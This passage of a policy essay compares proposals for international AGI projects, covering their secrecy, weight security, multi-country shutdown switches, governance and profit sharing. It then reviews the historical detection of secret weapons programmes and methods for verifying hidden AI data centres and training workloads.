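MAGIC's researchers would work on computers not connected to the internet, in small groups that could not freely share their results. The consortium would investigate their backgrounds and monitor their private lives, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. Even member governments would not automatically see the research. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for this secrecy: MAGIC might discover how to match a large system's performance with a smaller, easier-to-understand one, and anyone who applied the same method to the largest systems could make them far more powerful.

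The MAGIC proposal overstates how likely secrecy is to work. Its evidence is the Manhattan Project, which kept its secrets from most Americans but not from the Soviet Union. MAGIC would recruit from many more countries, including rivals, and recruits' home governments could pressure them.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that such a closed laboratory might produce fewer ideas. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. However, each extra laboratory would increase the risk of theft.

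Petropoulos and colleagues would keep only the dangerous part of the work closed. The laboratory's own staff would do work that could help an attacker, such as advanced hacking research, at a secure central site. Only full members could take part in this work, while partial members would join less sensitive projects. Universities and companies across Europe would do most of the other research. The laboratory could shut down a programme that hid information without a clear security reason.

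The laboratory would release its models in a similar way. It would publish the weights of the safest models and license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use them only on its own computers. Licensing is the weak point, because a thief could target whichever company guarded the weights worst. The laboratory would have to recognise that a model was too dangerous to license before it sent out the first copy.

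Intelsat for AGI would spread its data centres among the founding countries. Bostrom asks how any project with staff from many countries could keep its models secret, a problem that CERN's physicists never had. Five of the founders MacAskill chose already have arrangements for sharing secrets, which helps somewhat. The four chipmaking countries are outside that group, and their security services would have to meet the same standard. Dividing the encrypted weights among the founders would also help, because a thief who broke into one country's store would get only part of them.

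### What if the host takes over?

A project that spread its computers across many countries would be easier to steal from but harder for one government to seize. MAGIC would use a single site, which would reduce the risk of theft but allow a government to take control of the whole project by seizing one building. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China, but it is too small to stop a great power from taking the building by force.

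MacAskill's safeguards are mainly aimed at the United States. It would host half of the data centres, partly to win American support and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there. All the founding countries would hold parts of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

These protections would work best against a host that had seized the buildings but not yet started the system. A computer usually has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so a host that took over while the system was running might copy them from the machines. The host's engineers might also disconnect the switches. MacAskill proposes encrypting and dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

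He does not say how many leaders would have to agree to use the switches. If one were enough, any founder could demand concessions by threatening to stop the project, and a spy who got hold of a small country's switch could stop it too. If several had to agree, the host would have more time to act before they did.

Bostrom describes a version that avoids both extremes. Each country in a group would hold a secret digital key and use it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If there were nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the machines would stop once any six countries went silent. Cutting the cables would not help a host that had turned on its partners, because the machines would stop without the messages. The host could still try to alter the machines, but that might take time it could not spare.

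The danger would last for years, because MacAskill's treaty is interim. Governments would have until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that came sooner, to agree on permanent terms. As with Intelsat's interim agreement, the allies could lose their bargaining power before the final talks. If superintelligence arrived before those talks, the switches might be their only remaining leverage.

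### Power inside a monopoly

Anyone who wants to rule by force would want control of a project that nobody is allowed to compete with, and MacAskill counts this among his main doubts about his own plan. His treaty would forbid the project to train a system loyal to any one country or person, and changing the limits on its goals would be a major decision. He also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so most members would resist one who did, and each country would demand protection against the others.

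The argument depends on the members having real power to resist. The rule that requires six founders would give them some, but under the draft treaty's wording, a president who controlled the American vote might be able to change the rules without them. Also, only the project's own overseers could check for hidden loyalties, unless the treaty let outside auditors in.

Bostrom proposes splitting control between a company and its host government. The company could refuse to build a dangerous system, and the government could forbid the company to release one. In a national programme, the government would face no such refusal. Splitting control protects against a reckless company or a reckless government, but less well against the two acting together. Because Bostrom thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, he suggests regular meetings between company leaders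 and senior officials, or government representatives inside the company. Closer ties between the two would make the company's refusal less independent.

### Who would get the money?

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific discoveries made by single-task systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The consortium could share a cure for a disease with every member at almost no extra cost, so governments would have little to argue about. Sharing would become much more contentious once general systems began to replace paid work. Hausenloy and colleagues want members to share the gains from those systems fairly but offer no formula.

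The European laboratory would earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare compute, and its members could vote to share any profit. It would also give European companies models they could use without paying to develop them.

Under MacAskill's formula, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment. Half of the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them, and the other half in proportion to population. If the project made $1 trillion in profit and all 190 or so countries were in good standing, each would receive about $260 million, plus roughly $6 per inhabitant. The United States would receive $520 billion for its 52 per cent. The payments might matter to a very small country, but for most governments the access to AI and the promise about sovereignty would be worth more.

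Under Open Global Investment, the gains would go to people and institutions that could afford shares. Bostrom compares this with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans, and nobody else, would have one of 0.96. His model is therefore slightly less unequal by this measure, and taxes on the profits would reduce inequality further. But most company tax would go to the host country, and Bostrom accepts that other governments might prefer a project modelled on Intelsat for that reason.

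### Is it still a shared project without China?

MacAskill's plan meets Forethought's definition of an international project if six founders have to approve major decisions. Several governments would pay for the work, and any four of them could stop the release of a dangerous model. If the draft treaty's wording is kept, the case for calling the project international is much weaker, because the United States might be able to overrule all the other governments. The allies would then have little more than an investment, some data centres and their switches.

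MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would refuse to include it, though he hopes it will join later. To make that easier, he also leaves out Taiwan, even though it makes most advanced chips. China could buy equity like any other country. But even if it bought the entire 23 per cent on sale and received its part of the amount set aside for countries in good standing, it would have only about 24 per cent of the votes, and it would need more than a third to block a major decision.

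The nine founders would have 67 per cent of the vote, just over two-thirds, so they could outvote all the other countries combined, which would have at most 33 per cent. Britain or Japan could therefore have real but limited powers in a shared project, but for China it would be a larger American programme that sold shares.

MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only form of international control that the United States would accept. He thinks a United Nations project would be more legitimate but less feasible, and could become deadlocked in the Security Council. He also lists China's exclusion as a disadvantage, because it could lead to a race or a conflict. If the American-led countries merged their efforts, they might also lengthen their lead, which in the race models can make the leader more careful but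 the laggard more desperate.

The European design would divide control more evenly among its members, since none would have close to 52 per cent of the votes, but it would leave the United States and China racing. MAGIC is the only one of the government designs intended to include both countries from the start. They might not agree to join, and agreement is harder to reach while neither can tell how many votes it would have.

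### Why Bostrom prefers companies

Bostrom offers his model tentatively. He prefers it mainly because part of it already exists. Companies build the leading systems, and people in many countries own shares in some of those companies or their suppliers. Governments would not have to raise enormous sums or write a treaty first, and the companies' present owners would have less reason to resist. He also thinks foreign investors, especially rich and powerful ones, would have a personal reason to oppose sabotage or a seizure. He admits that China would probably keep its own projects, though it might pursue them with slightly less urgency.

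Bostrom argues that in American courts, shares may protect foreign partners better than a treaty does. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, the courts apply the newer law. Congress can therefore cancel the partners' treaty rights, much as the Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from the bomb in 1946. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

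One of Bostrom's own examples shows the limits of this protection. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. Its army seized the land in 1876 and 1877 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure had been illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign owners of a superintelligence company could likewise have a good claim to compensation but no say over the system. Bostrom acknowledges that the government might also freeze their shares under existing law in an emergency. Property law would protect their money better than their influence, and a rival state would care more about the influence.

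The paper drew several objections when the forum LessWrong republished it in August 2025. One reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he thought investing would make a catastrophe more likely. He complained that Bostrom's model would give an immense fortune to the founders and early investors who had taken that risk with everyone's lives. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to punish people retroactively for investing under the rules of the time. He said governments could still tax the winners, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion.

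Another reader worried that the people who ran a company could make its superintelligence serve them instead of the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials misuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. That is a fair reply when comparing his model with a national programme, but it doesn't help shareholders find out what the company has done. Owning a tenth of the company would not entitle a shareholder to inspect the weights.

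A third criticism was that the model depends on reliable courts and property rights, which investors might not find in China. Bostrom accepted that this made a Chinese version less likely, but thought one would still be better than a secret Chinese programme. If both countries adopted the model, each would need a way to check that the other's companies were as open as they claimed.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether to build AGI at all. One reader said that most people don't want superintelligence and have not consented to the risk. Bostrom replied that his paper compares ways of developing AGI and does not address whether anyone should. He added that he thinks researchers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down. MAGIC comes closest to meeting this reader's objection. It would begin with systems no more capable than those of 2023 and stop whenever it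 could not prove that the next one was safe. Its designers don't say how they would persuade governments to accept such a rule, or what a proof of safety would have to contain.

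## Have secret weapons programmes been found in time?

Both MAGIC and MacAskill's project would ban advanced AI development elsewhere, which would work only if members could catch a government that broke the ban. Governments have a mixed record of detecting secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes. They found a uranium plant in Iran and a reactor in Syria before either could supply material for a bomb. But a huge Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 17 years before a defector described it, and nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's bomb programme for about a decade. There have also been false alarms, one of which helped start a war.

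| Case | Hidden or alleged activity | Time before discovery | Main evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union** | Biological weapons research behind a civilian front | About 17 years | A defector in 1989 | More denials, then an admission in 1992 |
| **Iraq before 1991** | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | About a decade | Inspections after a lost war | Destruction of the programme and stronger inspection rules |
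| **Iran** | An unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz | About two years | US intelligence, exiles and satellite images | Inspections and a long dispute |
| **Syria** | An unfinished reactor for making plutonium | About six years | Intelligence, including photographs from inside | An Israeli air strike in 2007 |
| **Iraq in 2003** | Alleged weapons of mass destruction | Not applicable | Inspections found no revived nuclear programme | An American-led invasion |
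| **China in 2017** | An alleged "AGI Manhattan Project" | Not applicable | US officials reportedly found no evidence | A magazine reported the claim in 2026 |

### Biopreparat

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership approved a large programme to make bacteria and viruses more useful in war through genetic engineering. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) estimates that the Soviet Union broke the treaty for more than 20 years.

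The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov was the programme's leading scientific advocate. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably persuaded the leadership by warning that the US military was likely to make new weapons with genetic engineering, although Nixon had publicly given up such weapons. Several former programme scientists said that Ovchinnikov cared less about weapons than about political power and money for research. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he complained that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

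From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union built up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes that claimed to do civilian work. The first strong clue that the country was breaking the treaty banning biological weapons came from an accident in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility (The Guardian, 2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts blamed the military in 1980, but some allies and independent experts thought there was too little evidence (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

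Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow the following May. Soviet documents that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that officials decided to continue the cover-up and misled even President Mikhail Gorbachev. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

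After long negotiations, Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. The denials continued until 1992, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the programme and admitted that it had broken the treaty. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have again claimed that the programme was purely defensive, and Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders. Britain and the United States could learn what was happening from a well-placed witness, but without a right to inspect they had no quick way to prove it or stop it.

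### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Unlike the biological weapons treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. In the 1980s its inspectors went to Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that they saw only the facilities Iraq had declared, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret work in other buildings there. The Washington Institute reports that inspectors later found nuclear activities at 30 sites, of which Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha as containing nuclear material.

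The inspectors were doing the job governments had given them. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), an account by the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, explains that governments expected treaty members to keep their promises. They therefore asked the agency to check what countries declared, and did not give it the means to look for anything undeclared.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war of 1991, the ceasefire terms gave inspectors access to any place or person, but they still had trouble finding Iraq's secret weapons programme. The first team, in May, found bombed buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment and strewn with debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one.

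Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate the uranium-235 needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons, but the United States had since abandoned them, and some people considered them obsolete. Veterans of the American calutron programme helped study pictures of Tarmiya. In June a second team arrived unannounced at a military camp, where guards refused to let it in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by the back gate. Two others chased the convoy and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. In July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and almost 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

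The discovery owed a lot to luck. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would probably have had a small nuclear arsenal by the mid-1990s, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). But Kelley, who worked as an inspector in Iraq, Libya and South Africa, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that American intelligence had extensive information on the programme before the war, much of it from public sources. The United States knew, though the IAEA did not, that a fertiliser plant bombed by American aircraft was secretly producing refined uranium ore. The IAEA's inspectors might have found more in the 1980s if governments had told them where to look.

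The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that requires signatories to tell inspectors more and gives inspectors more power to visit suspicious facilities. The agency already had the right to demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it has tried to use it only twice, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley thinks the agency avoids such demands because they could start a crisis with the country concerned, and that it has in effect lost the right by using it so rarely.

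### Natanz and the Syrian reactor

Iran began building an enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that a secret nuclear facility was under construction there. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, disputes the credit the group often gets for finding the site in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He cites reports that American analysts had suspected the site for about a year and had given the IAEA its coordinates around mid-2002. He thinks someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who wrongly described it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied the information instead.

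Hiding the plant was not necessarily illegal. Iran's original agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). A government could therefore build almost an entire enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rules. But inspectors later found that Iran had failed to report other nuclear material and activities. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. Early discovery gave other governments time to negotiate, but the confrontation over Iran's programme lasted for years.

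Syria began building its reactor in the eastern desert in 2001, with North Korean help. The reactor could have made plutonium for bombs. American intelligence knew that the two countries had been cooperating since the late 1990s, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), but it uncovered the reactor only in 2007. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

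The Washington Times (2008) reported that the United States kept its evidence secret for seven months because it feared a wider war. In April 2008, American officials showed members of Congress photographs taken inside and around the building. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, called the building "a military site under construction", and his government had already demolished and buried what was left of it. American officials were confident that it was a reactor, but Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) cited a report that they had only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons programme.

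The IAEA could not settle the matter until after Assad fell in 2024. Its inspectors examined the excavated site in August 2026, and on 1 September the agency confirmed that the site had cooling equipment "consistent with a nuclear reactor", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The inspectors also found 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, at a second location. Syria's new government had revealed this location to the IAEA only in July, according to Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật*. The air strike had stopped the reactor, but inspectors did not learn of the stockpile until almost 19 years later.

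In both Iran and Syria, construction was slow enough for intelligence agencies to discover the work before it was finished. An intelligence explosion might happen too quickly for that.

### Two false alarms

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. During that time, Baute says, people treated their worst guesses as facts. Satellite pictures helped plan future inspections but could not show whether a building housed nuclear work. People who had left Iraq could exaggerate or invent stories that nobody could check. In 1991 Iraq had also secretly destroyed equipment and documents that could have shown what it no longer possessed, which made its innocence harder to prove.

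When inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq cooperated extensively, according to Kelley. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He asked for more time. The United States and its allies invaded that month, citing the alleged weapons as their main public reason. David Kay, who had led the American search for the weapons, said afterwards that "we were all wrong".

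Baute is naturally proud of his office's work, but the later searches supported its conclusion. In 2003, unlike in the 1980s, inspectors had wide powers and good records of what Iraq had owned. They reached the right conclusion about the nuclear programme before the war, but could not persuade governments to believe it or to wait. An AI inspectorate could have the same problem if its member governments had already decided that a rival was cheating.

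The false alarm about China is harder to assess, because the public evidence comes from one magazine article, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, they reported that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things."

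Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that Altman promised proof but never supplied it, and that officials who investigated found no evidence of the programme. One of them told the magazine anonymously that Altman's claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Neither Kanchwala nor Futurism quotes a reply from Altman to this accusation. Altman spoke to the reporters on the record, but Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* notes that he seemed unable to remember much about the accusations against him. The article also claimed that OpenAI's leaders had planned to make governments bid against each other, and OpenAI called that claim "ridiculous".

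If the New Yorker is right, Altman had no good evidence for what he told the officials. China could still have had a programme that the officials missed. Altman also stood to gain money from a rival's supposed progress, as Ovchinnikov had. The officials asked for evidence before acting, whereas fear of a German bomb had helped start the Manhattan Project before anyone could check how far Germany had got.

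### How much to trust a source

People were at least as important as sensors in uncovering these programmes. A satellite could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but it took Pasechnik to explain what the scientists inside were doing. In Iraq, photographs and inspections exposed the calutrons, but inspectors got many of the documents on bomb design only in 1995. Iraq handed them over after Hussein Kamel, the former head of the weapons programmes, left the country, because it expected him to reveal the secrets himself.

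Intelligence agencies with good sources can still miss something important. By the time Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in 2003, Western agencies had a clear view of its dealings with the smuggling network that supplied it. Yet Kelley says they were all surprised to learn that Libya also had drawings and instructions for building a bomb.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why one informant is seldom enough. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme. An informant would report one 80 per cent of the time if it existed and 20 per cent of the time if it did not, because he might be mistaken or want money. After he reports a programme, the chance that it exists is

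(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31 per cent.

A second report from an equally reliable and independent informant would raise the chance to 64 per cent, but if both informants had heard the same rumour, it would stay at 31 per cent. Analysts can easily count the same information twice. If Lewis is right about Natanz, anyone who treated the exiles' announcement as independent confirmation of the American intelligence made this mistake.

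Inspections can help correct such mistakes, but only if inspectors can visit places a government has not declared. Inspectors who see only declared sites may find nothing wrong there while secret work continues elsewhere, as happened in Iraq and South Africa. IAEA inspectors regularly visited three South African nuclear facilities and never found any weapons work, because the country was building its bombs at other sites. South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no duty to declare those sites.

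### The cases nobody knows about

South Africa had secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons by 1991 and announced this in 1993. Kelley counts seven nuclear devices, one more than some other accounts. The United States already knew of some of the facilities, but the world learned the full story largely because the South African government chose to tell it. Even though South Africa cooperated throughout, the IAEA took until 2010 to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was accounted for.

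A list of known cases leaves out programmes that are still secret, and may leave out those that governments ended without disclosing, so nobody can use it to calculate how often secret programmes are discovered. The average time before discovery is also probably too low, because it excludes the programmes that stayed hidden longest. False alarms can also go unrecorded. The public heard about the alleged Chinese AGI project nine years after Altman reportedly described it to officials, and only because journalists investigated him.

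The known cases also come disproportionately from governments that lost power or a war. Iraq had to open its sites after a military defeat, Russia admitted the biological weapons programme after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Syria revealed its uranium after Assad fell. South Africa disclosed its bombs as apartheid was ending. Outsiders could not count on a similar upheaval to expose a secret superintelligence programme in the United States or China.

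## Could a secret superintelligence programme be found?

A superintelligence programme would probably be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme, because the largest training runs need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and enormous amounts of electricity. But companies already run big data centres to sell AI services, so a government could hide its programme inside a publicly known data centre.

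A government that suspects a rival has three tasks. It must find data centres the rival has not declared, check what the declared ones are computing, and judge what the rival's researchers have learned. Satellites and spies can do much of the first task without the rival's help, but the second requires instruments or inspectors inside the data centres. The third is the hardest, because a better training method is only an idea and a finished model is a set of files. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors account for chips, which take up space, unlike algorithms. AI chips also have few other uses, while electricity has many.

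### The scale of a frontier data centre

Elon Musk's company xAI runs one of the largest AI data centres, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, Colossus has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts (MW). That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other site power. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI ranked a newer site, Colossus 2, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 630,000 chips, though other chips may need more or less.

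Satellite and aerial pictures are good for checking claims about a site of this size once analysts know where it is. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI had been seeking permits for only 15. The company began removing the extra ones after residents complained. That same month, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at a 100 MW data centre it was building in the United Arab Emirates, but satellite pictures showed that it had not finished the foundations.

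Overhead pictures are less good at showing how much computing power a site has. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's electrical power by counting its coolers, which gives a range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus. Nobody can count the chips from above, although pictures taken during construction sometimes show where the racks will go.

### Traces of an undeclared data centre

Investigators might start with chip sales, because few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would let an inspectorate follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If the inspectorate could not track a factory's output, member governments could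 stop production there.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, five times as many as Colossus has. The missing chips probably have many owners, so this figure is an upper limit on the size of a hidden data centre, not evidence that one exists. But the limit is too high to rule out a secret frontier programme by counting chips.

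Electricity records could also help investigators find a secret data centre, because data centres use a large and steady amount of power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Investigators could check that many sites, but they would also have to exclude factories that run all night and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. They would also need records from electricity companies, and a government hiding a programme would be unlikely to let the companies share them.

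Satellites can photograph sites without anyone's permission. Analysts can search the images for cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table gives each site's size in H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power.

| Size of site | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Chance of detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000 H100s** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on a small building | Good |
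| **1,000 H100s** | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| **100 H100s** | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The 10 MW boundary comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper pictures and other sources. However, FAS warns that analysts may be unable to find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look like warehouses and their designs vary between companies and countries. Both views can be right, because recognising a data centre in a picture of the right place is easier than searching a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would flag many buildings that are not data centres.

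Heat may help narrow the search. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which escapes through the roof and the coolers. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across. FAS expects this resolution to show useful detail at data centres but has not yet tested it.

Suppliers and staff leave traces that don't depend on the weather or roof design. A data centre needs transformers, generators and cooling plant as well as chips, and the companies that sell these have records of where the equipment went. Investigators could compare those records with building permits and company accounts. They could also notice when well-known researchers stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, not counting many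 of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Anyone who worked on a similar secret programme might talk to a foreign agency or an inspector, as Pasechnik did about Biopreparat.

Baker and colleagues point out that avoiding one kind of detection can create another kind of evidence. For example, a government that builds somewhere unusual to avoid satellites needs specialised contractors, whose employees become potential witnesses. But AI could reduce the number of witnesses if it takes over most research and engineering, since a secret project might then need only a few leaders and maintenance workers.

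Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. If the programme has to build a new site, investigators have more time to find it, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. A programme that takes over an existing data centre leaves no construction to see, so investigators would have to determine what the chips inside are being used for.

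### Six ways to check what a data centre is computing

Baker and colleagues assume that governments have agreed on rules and that each declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- the declared work is what the chips actually did;
- that work obeys the rules;
- the declared data centres did no large undeclared work;
- there are no large undeclared data centres.

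A cheat needs to succeed at only one of these, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all four points, so if one layer failed, the others might still work.

The table summarises what each layer needs. The time estimates come mainly from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

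| Layer | What it needs | How ready it is | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Chips that resist tampering and that both sides trust | Some features exist but are probably hackable | Several years for new features |
| **Network taps** | Vetted devices that record data passing between chips | Mostly designs | Months at best, more likely years |
| **Physical sensors** | Power meters or similar, and trusted computers to check the results | Small laboratory tests | Months at best for simple devices, longer for reliable analysis |
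| **Whistleblower programmes** | Protection for staff and regular contact with inspectors | Nearly ready | Fairly quick |
| **Interviews** | Access to staff and an agreed list of topics | Nearly ready | Fairly quick |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies with good sources | In use | None |

**Signed chip records.** Some AI chips already have secure boot, a feature meant to ensure that they run only approved system software. That software could make a chip sign a record of each job with a secret digital key. A signed record might confirm, for example, that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. These records would give inspectors the most detailed view of any layer, but only if the government that owns the chips cannot break into them.

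Chip security has a poor record so far. Researchers broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technology of this kind. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies, or the United States would have to trust chips designed by Huawei. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about 20 million frontier chips.

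**Network taps.** Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. A device on the cables could copy a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors could later compare it with the declared work. Because the device is separate from the chip, the two governments could design it together and build it with simpler, older manufacturing methods that both can inspect. The strongest version would have to record all communication between chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

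*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends this idea with a "Secure Gateway Device", still a schematic design, that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about a related device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). This secure processor sits beside an AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory, controls which other chips it can communicate with, and destroys the chip if someone tampers with the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

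**Physical sensors.** A chip's power use rises and falls in different patterns for different kinds of work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their program could tell with 97 per cent accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, even for models it had not seen before. Training was especially easy to recognise when the software was adjusting the model's weights. An operator can fake the power readings a chip reports, but faking the current in the cable is harder.

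The result is encouraging for one chip and an honest operator. At the same accuracy, the program would still misjudge about 6,000 of Colossus's 200,000 chips at any moment. Repeated measurements would help if the errors were random, but an operator who wanted to deceive inspectors would try to make them systematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that earlier programs reached 95 per cent accuracy on data from cooperative operators, but that nobody has systematically tested them against disguised work. Researchers have begun to study disguised work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses an H200's current to check an operator's declaration, and cites recordings with training hidden inside a declared service.

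**People.** The other three layers rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations so that they can recognise a lie. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, making it harder for a government to silence someone unnoticed. In interviews, inspectors could look for inconsistencies between colleagues' accounts. Intelligence agencies would continue to recruit agents and intercept messages with or without an agreement.

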